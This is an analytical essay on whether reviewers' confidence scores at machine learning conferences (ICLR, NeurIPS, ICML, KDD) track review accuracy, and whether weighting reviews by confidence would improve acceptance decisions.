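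Wang and colleagues collected Google Scholar citations for 1,183 accepted and 1,027 rejected papers from ICLR 2017 to 2019. Papers with higher ratings had more citations on average, even among the rejected papers, but citations for individual papers varied widely. Heavily cited papers also tended to have more divided reviewers. If that holds generally, judging reviewers by agreement and by citations can favour different people. A reviewer who sees the promise of an unusual paper before the others do would score badly on agreement but well on citations.

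### Topic and fame

A paper on a fashionable subject can get more citations than a better paper on an unfashionable one. When Hoepner and colleagues grouped ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between ratings and citations became stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

Comparing papers by the same author removes much of this problem, since the author's fame is the same and the topics are usually similar. Su and colleagues made this comparison for ICML 2023, where they had asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers. They counted citations over the 16 months from July 2023 and compared each author's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked papers, separately for accepted and rejected papers.

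| Papers sorted by | Accepted: top | Accepted: bottom | Rejected: top | Rejected: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round rating | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Final rating | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |

Only the citation gaps by authors' ranking are statistically significant. Higher-rated papers also averaged more citations, but these are plain averages, and a single paper with 979 citations strongly affects them. Its authors had ranked that paper first, but its final rating was 5, lower than the ratings of their other submissions. Unlike Cortes and Lawrence, Su and colleagues found almost no difference in citations by rating among rejected papers. The shorter period may be one reason, and another may be that part of the 2014 correlation came from topic and fame.

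Authors know their papers far better than reviewers do, and they were much better at picking out the ones that others would cite. Yet authors at NeurIPS 2021 had overestimated their chances of acceptance by a factor of three. People can therefore be badly overconfident and still know which of their papers are best, and expertise might similarly help reviewers identify the better papers. This is only indirect evidence, because authors also decide which of their papers to promote. Su and colleagues found that the gap in citations remained when they left out self-citations and that it appeared within two months of the conference's opening.

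### When acceptance brings the citations

Accepted papers appear earlier and get an audience at the conference, so acceptance itself probably increases citations. For this reason, Cortes and Lawrence analysed accepted and rejected papers separately.

The problem is worse for the interaction, because area chairs may listen more to confident reviewers. Suppose that all ratings are guesses, that area chairs follow whichever reviewer is most confident, and that acceptance doubles a paper's citations. Only confident ratings would then predict citations, so d would be positive even though those ratings were also guesses.

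Separating accepted from rejected papers removes this effect but creates a bias in the other direction. A paper accepted despite a low rating from a confident reviewer probably had considerable other strengths, and it may well be cited a lot. Such papers make confident ratings look less accurate than they are, and the bias is larger for the reviewers whom area chairs trust most. Analyzing all papers together will therefore tend to overstate d, while analyzing the two groups separately will tend to understate it, so a positive d in both analyses would be fairly convincing.

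### Cited but wrong

Citations are weakest as a test of whether reviewers judged a paper's correctness accurately. Researchers sometimes cite papers to criticise them, and they also cite wrong results whose errors nobody has found yet. If a confident reviewer marks a paper down for a real error and the paper is later widely cited, the review counts as inaccurate.

Hoepner and colleagues found some evidence that citations depend little on a paper's details. They trained a model on titles and abstracts alone to predict which of two ICLR papers had more citations, and it was right 65% of the time. Giving similar models the rest of the paper helped only marginally. Phrases that announced impressive results, such as a speedup over the best existing systems, raised a paper's predicted citations. A title and abstract contain the claims but not the proofs or experiments behind them, so much of what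 is predictable about citations has little to do with whether the claims are correct.

Reviewers are also not asked to forecast citations. Under the NeurIPS 2014 instructions, they were to consider soundness, clarity, originality and significance, and to score impact separately because a technically strong paper might lead to little further work. A reviewer who confidently gave such a paper an 8 may have been right even if it was rarely cited.

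### How large a test would have to be

None of these studies tests whether ratings predict citations better when reviewers are more confident. Cortes and Lawrence correlated each score with citations separately. Wang and colleagues had ratings, confidence scores and citations for the same papers, but they analysed confidence and citations separately. Hoepner and colleagues published a dataset containing all three, but compared confidence only with ratings. Researchers could now use that dataset to run the missing regression, at least for accepted papers.

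Comparing how well confident reviewers' ratings and other reviewers' ratings correlate with citations would probably be inconclusive. The ICLR correlation of 0.15 is for the average of a paper's ratings, and a single rating would correlate with citations at only about 0.10. In the more favourable case worked out earlier from the 2023 ratings, confident reviewers' ratings correlate with merit at 0.52 and other reviewers' at 0.45. If the correlations with citations differed by the same proportion, they would be only about 0.015 apart. With 4,920 papers, the margin of error on that difference would be more than 0.03, even if every paper had both kinds of reviewer.

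A study would need roughly 25,000 papers to detect the difference. ICLR reviewed about 42,000 from 2023 to 2026, but most are too recent to have collected many citations, and researchers would have to trace the rejected ones.

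## Confidence against expert re-review, missed errors and reproducibility

Citations depend little on whether a paper is correct. Experts' judgements of the reviews, errors that reviewers should have caught, and attempts to reproduce the results are more directly related to correctness. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of confidence scores with any of these standards, but several studies recorded confidence or collected data that would allow one.

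### Experts judge the reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), 7,740 people judged the quality of 9,870 reviews from NeurIPS 2022. The judges were the reviewed papers' area chairs, reviewers and authors, along with outside researchers who knew the subject. For each review they judged, they gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and said how far they agreed with four statements, one of which was that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper.

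The judges disagreed about reviews roughly as much as reviewers disagree about papers. When two judges scored the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28 to 32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random guessing. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted the model that Cortes and Lawrence had used for ratings. With the variance in review quality set to 1, the variance in the judges' generosity was about 0.45 (authors varied more), and the variance of opinion was 1.47. Two judges' scores of the same review should therefore correlate at 1/(1 + 0.45 + 1.47) = 0.34, which is almost the same as the correlation between two final ratings of one ICLR paper.

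Judges also preferred longer reviews, even when the extra text was useless. Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews averaging 268 words and padded them to an average of 755 by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers. They randomly gave each of 458 outside judges either an original or a padded version. Judges gave the padded reviews an average score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Among the four statements, which judges answered on a five-point scale, padding had the largest effect on coverage (0.83 points) and the smallest on understanding (0.25).

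Confident reviewers write more, so length bias could make them look better than they are. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* finds that their sections on a paper's weaknesses in particular tend to be longer. In the older ICLR data, level 5 reviews were 76 words longer than level 3 reviews. If judges reward padding in proportion to its length, those extra words would add only about 0.09 points to a review's score, even if all of them were useless. Length bias alone could not explain a much larger gap in judged quality.

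Authors would be poor judges of whether confident reviewers write more accurate reviews. They scored reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejecting it, even though other judges had scored the two about equally. Since confident reviewers tend to give lower ratings, authors would score their reviews lower for that reason alone.

The main results of the NeurIPS study don't include confidence, but its data could probably be used to settle whether experts rate confident reviews as better. If confidence had a correlation of 0.10 with the quality of a review, its correlation with a single judge's score would be about 0.10 × √0.34 = 0.06, and 5,000 reviews would be enough to detect that. However, according to the summary that Goldberg and colleagues gave to the Peer Review Congress, the judges saw each review's scores as well as its text,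 so a confidence score of 5 may have swayed some of them.

A review that judges rate highly can still be wrong about the paper, since few judges will have checked the proofs. Goldberg and colleagues cite an experiment from medicine that gives some reassurance. Reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and editors gave somewhat higher quality scores to those who had reported more of the flaws.

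Automated measures avoid some of the judges' biases but are further from measuring accuracy. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) scores reviews by how much they contain, how easily authors can act on them, and how closely they refer to the paper. A confident but mistaken review could score well on all three. The method also discards the review's non-text fields, including the confidence score.

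### Better reviews without higher confidence

An experiment at ICML 2020 recorded both reviewers' confidence and the judged quality of their reviews. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested whether very junior researchers could review well with some help. They asked students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading US universities, to review one of 19 papers that had no public reviews. Of the 134 people who did, they invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to review for the conference, and mentored them. Area chairs, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, then rated each review as failing to meet expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3).

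The table gives the averages, including the answers to ICML's separate questions on confidence and expertise.

| | Scale | Novices | Usual pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged quality | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Confidence | 1–4 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Expertise | 1–4 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Length in characters | – | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Textual match between reviewer and paper | 0–1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Area chairs judged the novices' reviews to be better than those of other reviewers, but the novices were no more confident. Their confidence scores therefore did not reflect the difference in quality picked out by the trial review used to choose them.

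The difference in quality may be smaller than it looks. The novices' reviews were about 1,900 characters longer, or roughly 300 words. At the rate found at NeurIPS 2022, that much padding would add about 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.12 on this three-point scale. Length bias could therefore explain up to two-thirds of the gap if the extra text was worthless, though it probably had some value. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues also note that the novices had fewer papers to review and that those papers suited them better. A better match should raise confidence too, so the novices might have been less confident than the usual pool if the papers had suited both groups equally.

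ICML 2020's separate questions on expertise and confidence also help explain why invited reviewers at NIPS 2016 were more confident than volunteers. Invited reviewers at ICML reported somewhat more expertise than self-nominated reviewers (3.01 against 2.92), but almost the same confidence (3.04 against 3.02). At NIPS 2016, the top confidence level required the reviewer to be an expert, so much of the gap in confidence that year may have been a gap in expertise.

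ICML could easily check whether the more confident reviews within each group were better, because it has a confidence score and an area chair's judgement for about 11,700 of these reviews.

In a medical study, *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) had 80 doctoral students review one manuscript for *The BMJ* before an 18-week course and another after it. Two editors scored each review from 1 to 5 without knowing whether it was written before or after the course. Average quality rose by 0.36 points, while the students' confidence in reviewing, also on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.5 to 3.9. The two scales aren't interchangeable, and the confidence question was about reviewing in general, not about one paper. Still, a large rise in confidence accompanied a modest rise in quality, so a confidence score of 4 may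 not mean the same thing from a newly trained reviewer as from an untrained one.

### What self-rated expertise can validate

Researchers who build software for assigning papers to reviewers often treat people's ratings of their own expertise as ground truth. *RATE* (2026) describes these ratings as widely regarded as the "gold standard" because of their high reliability, but this is not evidence that reviewers' confidence scores track the accuracy of their reviews.

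In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) asked 58 computer scientists to name five to ten papers they had read in the past year and rate their expertise in reviewing each one. The scale ran from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect of the paper) in steps of 0.25. These 477 ratings are better informed than the preferences reviewers state before a conference after seeing only titles and abstracts.

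Researchers' ratings of their own expertise can be used to test assignment algorithms, which compare a paper's text with a reviewer's publications to predict which of two papers the reviewer is better qualified to review. When a researcher's ratings of two papers were far apart, the algorithms' predictions contradicted the ratings 12 to 30% of the time. When the researcher claimed high expertise on both papers, this rose to 36 to 43%.

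These figures also provide a weak check on the researchers' self-ratings. Self-rated expertise isn't arbitrary, because it usually matches a person's publication record when the differences are large. But the participants deliberately chose papers across the whole range of their expertise, whereas conferences try to assign papers that reviewers know something about. That is more like the harder comparison, where publication records and self-ratings agree only a little more often than chance. The data don't show which is right when they disagree.

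The dataset can't show whether people who rate themselves highly write more accurate reviews, because the participants didn't write any. It also can't show which of two people is the better judge of a paper, since only 13 of the 463 papers appear in it more than once. To test accuracy, the same people could review the papers they rated themselves on, and their reviews could be checked independently.

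### Planted errors

Errors deliberately planted in a manuscript provide the most definite standard for judging a review's accuracy. Medical journals have run most of the experiments that use them. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions.

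Training reviewers doesn't help much. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to training or a control group. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from this and other trials that training may help reviewers detect errors slightly better.

A checklist may help more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. Each used an online tool to check one manuscript for eight reporting requirements and for any change to the trial's main outcome. Judged against two specialists' assessments, the juniors were right on an average of 6.39 of the nine points, and the journals' usual reviewers on 5.03. The comparison favours the tool, because it required an answer on every point and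 ordinary reviewing doesn't. But the result suggests that inexperienced people can be accurate when they know exactly what to check. By contrast, reviewers who choose the top confidence level at NeurIPS state only that they checked "carefully".

None of these results separates reviewers by confidence or by whether they said they had checked the details, so it is unknown whether reviewers who report checking carefully catch more errors. The low overall detection rates do show that reviewers could easily be overconfident. If a typical machine learning reviewer also misses two-thirds of serious errors, level 5 reviewers would have to be far better than average to justify their certainty.

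In computing, experiments with planted errors have mostly tested language models. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and that models found 7 of the errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system caught 81% of the errors planted in machine learning papers, while some open-weight systems caught fewer than 5%.

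Whether people or models catch an error depends on its kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them, and together they caught 93. The seven that all the systems missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Reading every line closely is little help with an omission, because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. A test of human reviewers should include both omissions and errors in the text itself, since careful checking and knowledge of the field could each matter for different errors.

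One recent set of human reviews contains both confidence scores and reported problems. *FARS* (2026) presents a system that writes research papers automatically, and 55 researchers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of its papers. An integrity audit flagged problems in 47 of the reviews, covering 39 papers. The flags would have covered about 42 papers if reviewers had raised them at random and about 23 if reviewers had always agreed, so a flag from one reviewer hardly made a flag from another more likely. Either many reviewers overlooked real problems or many flags were mistaken. Checking the papers would show which, and whether the reviewers who were right had been more confident, although 47 flags are too few for a precise answer.

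Reviewers also make false claims, such as saying that a paper lacks an experiment that is in its appendix. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used a language model to score the correctness of the claims in one review of each accepted paper from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. ICLR's reviews scored slightly higher. Comparing these scores with reviewers' confidence could show whether confident reviewers make fewer false claims. However, the model's input included the authors' replies, so it may have scored some valid criticisms as incorrect because the authors denied them.

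### Mistakes in published papers

Audits of published papers look for real errors rather than deliberately inserted ones. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty proofs and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers and 31% of NeurIPS papers had at least one that might change a result or mislead readers.

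The researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held throughout, the checker's average of 4.66 reported mistakes per paper would imply about 6.5 actual mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832/0.60).

Two of their examples show how familiarity with the field and careful checking, which are different parts of the confidence scale, could each matter. An ICLR 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. A reviewer could have checked every equation without noticing, but someone who had used the dataset would probably have caught the error. In an ICLR 2021 paper, a proof assumed that two graphs with the same final representation must also have the same end nodes, which doesn't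 follow. Catching that error took careful checking rather than familiarity with the field.

Reviewers' confidence at NeurIPS hardly changed while more mistakes got through review. Reported mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and still rose when Bianchi and colleagues counted only those in the first ten pages. The share of reviews with a confidence of 4 or 5 was 59% in 2021 and 58% in 2024. Reviewers did not necessarily become less accurate, because authors may have submitted papers with more mistakes.

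The audit can't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch. It covers only published papers, and authors normally correct the errors that reviewers point out. Some mistakes may also have entered during the final revision, after the reviewers had finished. Measuring that share requires the versions that reviewers read, including those of rejected papers.

### Reproducibility

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019, with a policy on sharing code, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, note that some NeurIPS reviewers found the checklist answers helpful, but this doesn't show that their assessments became more accurate.

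AI agents, which can run code and carry out long tasks on their own, have since made papers far easier to reproduce. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the website AlphaXiv organised an attempt to reproduce the main claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

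This is the most promising source for a comparison with confidence, because ICML brought back its five-level confidence score in the same year. One could take papers that had both a confident and a less confident reviewer, and check whose ratings better separated the 266 fully reproduced papers from the roughly 500 with a falsified or contested claim. Nobody seems to have done this, or compared the reproduction results with ratings at all.

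But reproduction results are a noisy standard. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Dong and colleagues mention a reproduction that compared running times in different units, which led the organisers to withdraw a finding that the paper was wrong. Failure to reproduce a result often has little to do with the paper's correctness. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best reproduction rate was 41% when authors had released their code, data and trained models, and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper.

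Dong and colleagues found the same problem when they audited 36 papers at a small conference, STAI-X 2026. Of 85 checks that didn't succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for a correction or an explanation. For example, the full experiment might take too long to run, or the data might be private. A reviewer who had confidently praised one of these papers would look wrong if every failed reproduction counted against the paper. A fair comparison should therefore use only claims that someone refuted, and leave out those that nobody managed to test.

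### A feasible test

Reviews from ICLR 2021 and 2022, which predate ChatGPT and include those of rejected papers, would allow a direct test of whether confident reviewers catch more errors. The test would have four steps:

1. Pick 2,000 submissions at random, in the version that the reviewers read, and run an error checker on them.
2. Have experts verify the potentially serious mistakes without seeing the reviews. If the rates that Bianchi and colleagues found apply, there would be about 700 mistakes to verify in about 480 papers, and perhaps 400 papers would have at least one real one.
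3. Have other readers, who can't see the confidence scores, record which reviews point out a verified mistake and which ones allege a mistake that isn't there.
4. Compare reviewers at levels 4 and 5 with reviewers of the same paper at levels 1 to 3.

A measure of reviewers' accuracy has to include their false criticisms, because confident reviewers write more about a paper's weaknesses, and a reviewer who objects to everything will sometimes be right. The confidence scores should also be the ones reviewers gave before the authors replied, so the saved copies of the ICLR 2022 website from that stage would be useful.

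With four reviews per paper, about 320 of the 400 papers should have reviewers from both groups. If confident reviewers caught 30% of serious mistakes and the others 20%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so the test would detect that difference but would probably miss one of 3 points. The checker's training data may also include some of these public reviews, which would make it more likely to find the mistakes they mention.

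This test wouldn't show whether reviewers who say they checked the details catch more errors, because ICLR's confidence scale in those years didn't mention checking the mathematics. ICML 2025 would be better for that because its reviewers named the proofs they had checked. For proofs with verified mistakes, the organisers could compare how often reviewers who listed the proof caught the mistake with how often the paper's other reviewers did. But some reviewers were using language models by then, and a model may have found the mistake for them.

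## Would weighting reviews by confidence improve decisions?

Weighting reviews by confidence would probably improve decisions very little. Confident reviewers seem somewhat more informative at ICLR, but the difference is so small that a plain average loses almost nothing by ignoring it, and weights that exaggerate it make decisions worse. Nobody appears to have compared a conference's decisions with and without confidence weights, so these conclusions rely on calculations based on how much reviewers agree. The calculations treat a review as accurate if it is close to what all the paper's reviewers have in common.

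### How area chairs use the score now

Recent guides mostly tell area chairs not to rely on the confidence score. NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) already included the remark that the score may reflect personality, and they credit the advice to Chris Williams and John Lafferty. AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, adopted a softer version of this advice for its 2026 meeting. Its *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) tell area chairs to judge the quality of a review "rather than confidence scores alone", which leaves the score some role.

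Other venues discourage averaging altogether. ICML (2026) wants recommendations based on the content of the reviews rather than on average or other aggregate scores, and gives area chairs no advice about confidence. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-processing conferences, reminds area chairs in its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) that they are experts and don't have to average the scores. It deals with reviewer expertise earlier, by having area chairs check that at least one of a paper's three reviewers, and ideally two, is past the student stage.

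Some smaller venues have used a formula to weight reviews by confidence. *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming* (Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann, 2011) describes averaging the ratings, possibly with confidence weights, as a common method. Its example is COMSOC-2010, a workshop on computational social choice where 21 reviewers rated 57 papers from −3 to 3. The program committee ranked the papers by confidence-weighted average and accepted the 40 that scored above 0.6.

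Roos and colleagues then ranked the papers again, correcting for harsh and generous reviewers and ignoring confidence. Only two of the 40 accepted papers would have lost their places. The confidence weights therefore can't have mattered much, unless dropping them and adding the correction had opposite effects that partly cancelled out. But a workshop that accepts 70% of its papers has few close decisions for the weights to change.

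It is less clear whether area chairs at the large conferences give confident reviewers more influence. Wu, Xi and Zhang used logistic regression on their review collection to predict a paper's acceptance from a review's confidence score and the aspects the review discussed. The coefficient for confidence was −0.117 (standard error 0.015), so each extra level of confidence went with 11% lower odds of acceptance, equivalent to a 32% chance instead of 35%.

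But the regression leaves out the reviewer's rating. At ICLR 2023, ratings fell by about a quarter of a point for each additional level of confidence. That drop alone would produce the coefficient if one extra rating point from one reviewer raised the odds of acceptance by about 60%, and ratings very likely matter at least that much. We would therefore expect this result even if area chairs never looked at the confidence score.

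A better test would rerun the citation regression, including its interaction term, to predict decisions instead of citations. If area chairs give more weight to confident reviewers, an extra rating point from a confident reviewer should raise a paper's chances of acceptance more than one from an unsure reviewer. *Area Chairs vs Paper Weights*, a 2026 essay written with an AI coding tool, examines how closely public decisions follow confidence-weighted ratings. It finds that the ratings predict ICLR's decisions well, although area chairs sometimes overrule a majority of reviewers. But a plain average might predict the decisions just as well, so this doesn't show that confidence affects them.

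### The best weights

Suppose that reviewer i's rating is the paper's quality plus an error. The errors average zero, are independent of one another, and have variance σᵢ². If reviewer i gets weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the error of the weighted average has variance

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ².

Shifting a small amount of weight δ from reviewer j to reviewer i changes the error variance of the weighted average by about 2δ(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). At the minimum, no such shift can reduce the variance, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every reviewer. The best weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ², the reviewer's precision, so a reviewer with half another's error variance should count twice as much.

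With these weights the precisions simply add up, and the variance of the error is one divided by their sum. A plain average has an error variance of (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)/n². Zahorodnii and colleagues give the same two formulas. Dividing the plain average's variance by the best one gives

plain / best = (mean variance) × (mean precision).

This ratio is 1 when all reviewers are equally precise, and it grows slowly at first as their precision diverges. The table shows the ratio for two reviewers, along with the effect of the opposite mistake, giving one reviewer extra weight when both are equally precise.

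| Assumed ratio of precisions | Extra error variance if the ratio is real but the weights are equal | Extra error variance if the weights follow the ratio but the reviewers are equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The two mistakes are about equally harmful, so a conference should use large weights only if it has good evidence of large differences. The formula also assumes independent errors. If confident reviewers tend to make the same errors, they should get less weight than the formula gives them.

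### What the KDD 2009 model learned

One conference did estimate reviewers' precision from what they said about themselves. KDD, a data mining conference, received 537 papers in 2009, and 199 reviewers wrote 1,610 reviews. Each review had a rating from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and one of three expertise levels: informed outsider, knowledgeable or expert. Flach, Spiegler and colleagues, in *Novel Tools To Streamline the Conference Review Process*, describe a model that researchers at Microsoft built to make the ratings comparable. It treats each rating as the outcome of three steps:

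1. The paper has a true quality, which nobody observes.
2. The reviewer forms an impression equal to the quality plus an error. The precision of the error depends only on the expertise level the reviewer chose.
3. The reviewer turns the impression into a rating by comparing it with five thresholds. The standard thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, but each reviewer has their own version, and a generous reviewer's are lower.

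For example, an impression of 3.4 falls between the standard thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5, so it becomes a 3, a weak reject. A reviewer whose middle threshold is 3.3 would score the same impression as a 4, a weak accept.

The model can separate harsh reviewers from weak papers because each paper had about three reviewers and each reviewer had about eight papers. It started with the same assumption about precision for all three expertise levels, so the higher precision it learned for experts was not built in. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions*, a tutorial for the software behind the model, gives the learned precisions as 1.287 for informed outsiders, 1.462 for knowledgeable reviewers and 1.574 for experts.

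This is some of the best evidence that reviewers' self-assessments contain usable information, but it bears only indirectly on confidence. KDD asked reviewers about their expertise. When ICML asked about expertise and confidence separately in 2020, some groups of reviewers differed in expertise but reported almost the same confidence. The model also has no independent standard for a paper's merit, so its precision measures how closely reviewers' ratings match a quality inferred from everyone's ratings.

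Reporting the figures to three decimal places also makes the ordering look more certain than it is. Experts were 22% more precise than outsiders, but if the reviews were split evenly between the levels, about 540 each, chance alone could produce a difference of about that size. The conference kept its data confidential, so no one outside it can check.

### One reviewer of each kind

In this example, a KDD paper has one outsider, one knowledgeable reviewer and one expert, and we count only the error in their impressions, not the differences in their thresholds.

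| Reviewer | Precision | Error variance | Best weight | Naive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed outsider | 1.287 | 0.777 | 29.8% | 16.7% |
| Knowledgeable | 1.462 | 0.684 | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| Expert | 1.574 | 0.635 | 36.4% | 50.0% |

The naive weights come from numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 and using those numbers as weights, which is the obvious thing to do with a self-rating. The error variance of the average is then:

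- Equal weights: (0.777 + 0.684 + 0.635) / 9 = 0.2329.
- Best weights: 1 / (1.287 + 1.462 + 1.574) = 0.2313.
- Naive weights: (1 × 0.777 + 4 × 0.684 + 9 × 0.635) / 36 = 0.2564.

The best weights reduce the error variance by 0.7%, about as much as adding a fiftieth of a review would. The naive weights increase it by 10%, which is like losing more than a quarter of a review. Naive weights of 1 to 3 would be right only if an expert were three times as precise as an outsider, and the ratio estimated with the model is 1.22.

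Weighting looks even less useful when reviewers' thresholds differ. As a rough guide, suppose these differences add an error variance of 1 to every rating, close to the model's initial assumption. This adds the same amount of noise to all three reviewers, so their relative differences shrink. The best weights then reduce the error variance by only 0.1%, while the naive weights raise it by 14%.

Flach and colleagues report that the KDD chairs used the model's scores to find papers that needed another look, not to make decisions.

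### The same calculation for ICLR

ICLR's data include actual confidence scores. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the error variance of reviews in the first round of ICLR 2025 was 3.93 for reviewers with a confidence of 4 or 5 and 5.10 for those with a confidence of 1 to 3, on a scale where the variance in quality is 1. The confident reviewers were therefore 5.10/3.93 = 1.3 times as precise. On this scale, an average with error variance V has a correlation of 1/√(1 + V) with quality.

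For a paper with two confident reviewers and one less confident one:

- Equal weights give an error variance of (3.93 + 3.93 + 5.10) / 9 = 1.440 and a correlation of 0.640.
- The best weights (36%, 36% and 28%) give an error variance of 1.418 and a correlation of 0.643.

If ratings follow bell curves and the conference accepts the top 32%, such a gain on every paper would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in that top 32% by less than 0.2 percentage points. At ICLR 2025, which had 11,423 reviewed papers, that is about six papers. Adding a fourth reviewer of the less confident kind would raise the correlation from 0.640 to 0.685, a gain about 16 times as large.

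Even this small gain requires ratings on a common quality scale, and reviewers' raw ratings are not on one. Confident reviewers' ratings vary more, both between papers and among reviews of the same paper. Less confident reviewers may be keeping their ratings close to the average, or the papers they reviewed may really have differed less in quality. The best weight for the raw ratings depends on which explanation is right. The table gives the best weight for a confident reviewer in each case, with a less confident reviewer counting as 1.

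| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings converted to a common quality scale | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| Ratings as entered, if less confident reviewers stay closer to the average | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Ratings as entered, if less confident reviewers' papers differ less | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

If less confident reviewers give ratings closer to the average, the best weights for the unadjusted ratings are nearly equal. A plain average of the 2025 ratings then comes within 0.0002 of the best possible correlation with quality. Weighting by typical confidence scores of 4, 4 and 3 would lower the correlation by about 0.002. If the papers differ less, confident reviewers should get slightly less weight than the others.

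The plain average does so well because cautious reviewers already partly discount their own impressions when they are unsure. The two reviewers from earlier, with error variances of 1 and 4, moved their ratings half and a fifth of the way from the average to their impressions. A plain average of their ratings therefore counts their impressions in the ratio 2.5 to 1. The ideal ratio is 4 to 1, so the ratings need weights of only 1.6 to 1. Weighting the ratings 4 to 1 would discount the unsure reviewer too much, because that reviewer's rating already allows for some of the uncertainty.

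### Why other figures suggest three to one

The ICLR 2023 agreement figures of 0.49 at confidence level 5 and 0.24 at level 2 seem to support a much larger weight ratio, about three to one.

Much of the discrepancy arises because one ratio compares the two ends of the scale and the other compares broad groups. If precision rises by the same proportion with each level of confidence, a ratio of 3 between levels 2 and 5 is a ratio of about 1.45 per level. Reviewers at 4 or 5 are on average only about 1.4 levels above those at 1 to 3, so the ratio between the groups should be about 1.7. In the first-round data, it is 1.48 for 2023 and 1.30 for 2025. Under the same assumption, these ratios imply that level 5 should get 2.3 times the weight of level 2 in 2023 and 1.8 times in 2025.

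The rest of the gap probably comes from the problems described earlier, because the figures of 0.49 and 0.24 are based on few pairs of reviewers and most likely on final ratings. Like the group figures, they also apply to a common quality scale and overstate the weights needed for ratings as reviewers entered them.

If a three-to-one weighting were right, it would noticeably help papers with one reviewer at confidence level 5 and two at level 2, raising the correlation between the average score and quality from 0.74 to 0.78. But such papers are uncommon. If reviewers chose their levels independently, at the rates seen at ICLR 2025, only about 8% of papers with four reviewers would have at least one at level 5 and at least one at level 2.

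### When confident reviewers rate lower

The formula for the best weights assumes that no group of reviewers is systematically harsher, but confident reviewers give slightly lower ratings. Weighting their reviews more heavily therefore lowers a paper's average rating for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Suppose reviewers at confidence level 3 give an average paper a 5 and those at level 5 give it a 4.5, which is about the difference at ICLR 2023. One average paper has three reviewers at level 3, so its average rating is 5. Another, equally good, has one reviewer at level 5 and two at level 3, so its average is (4.5 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.83. If the level 5 review counts double, that average falls to (2 × 4.5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 4.75, and the unfair gap between the papers grows from 0.17 points to 0.25. That can matter near the acceptance threshold, where many papers have almost the same average.

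Weighting by confidence does harm because papers have different mixes of reviewers, so it lowers some papers' scores more than others. If it lowered every score equally, the conference could compensate by lowering its acceptance threshold.

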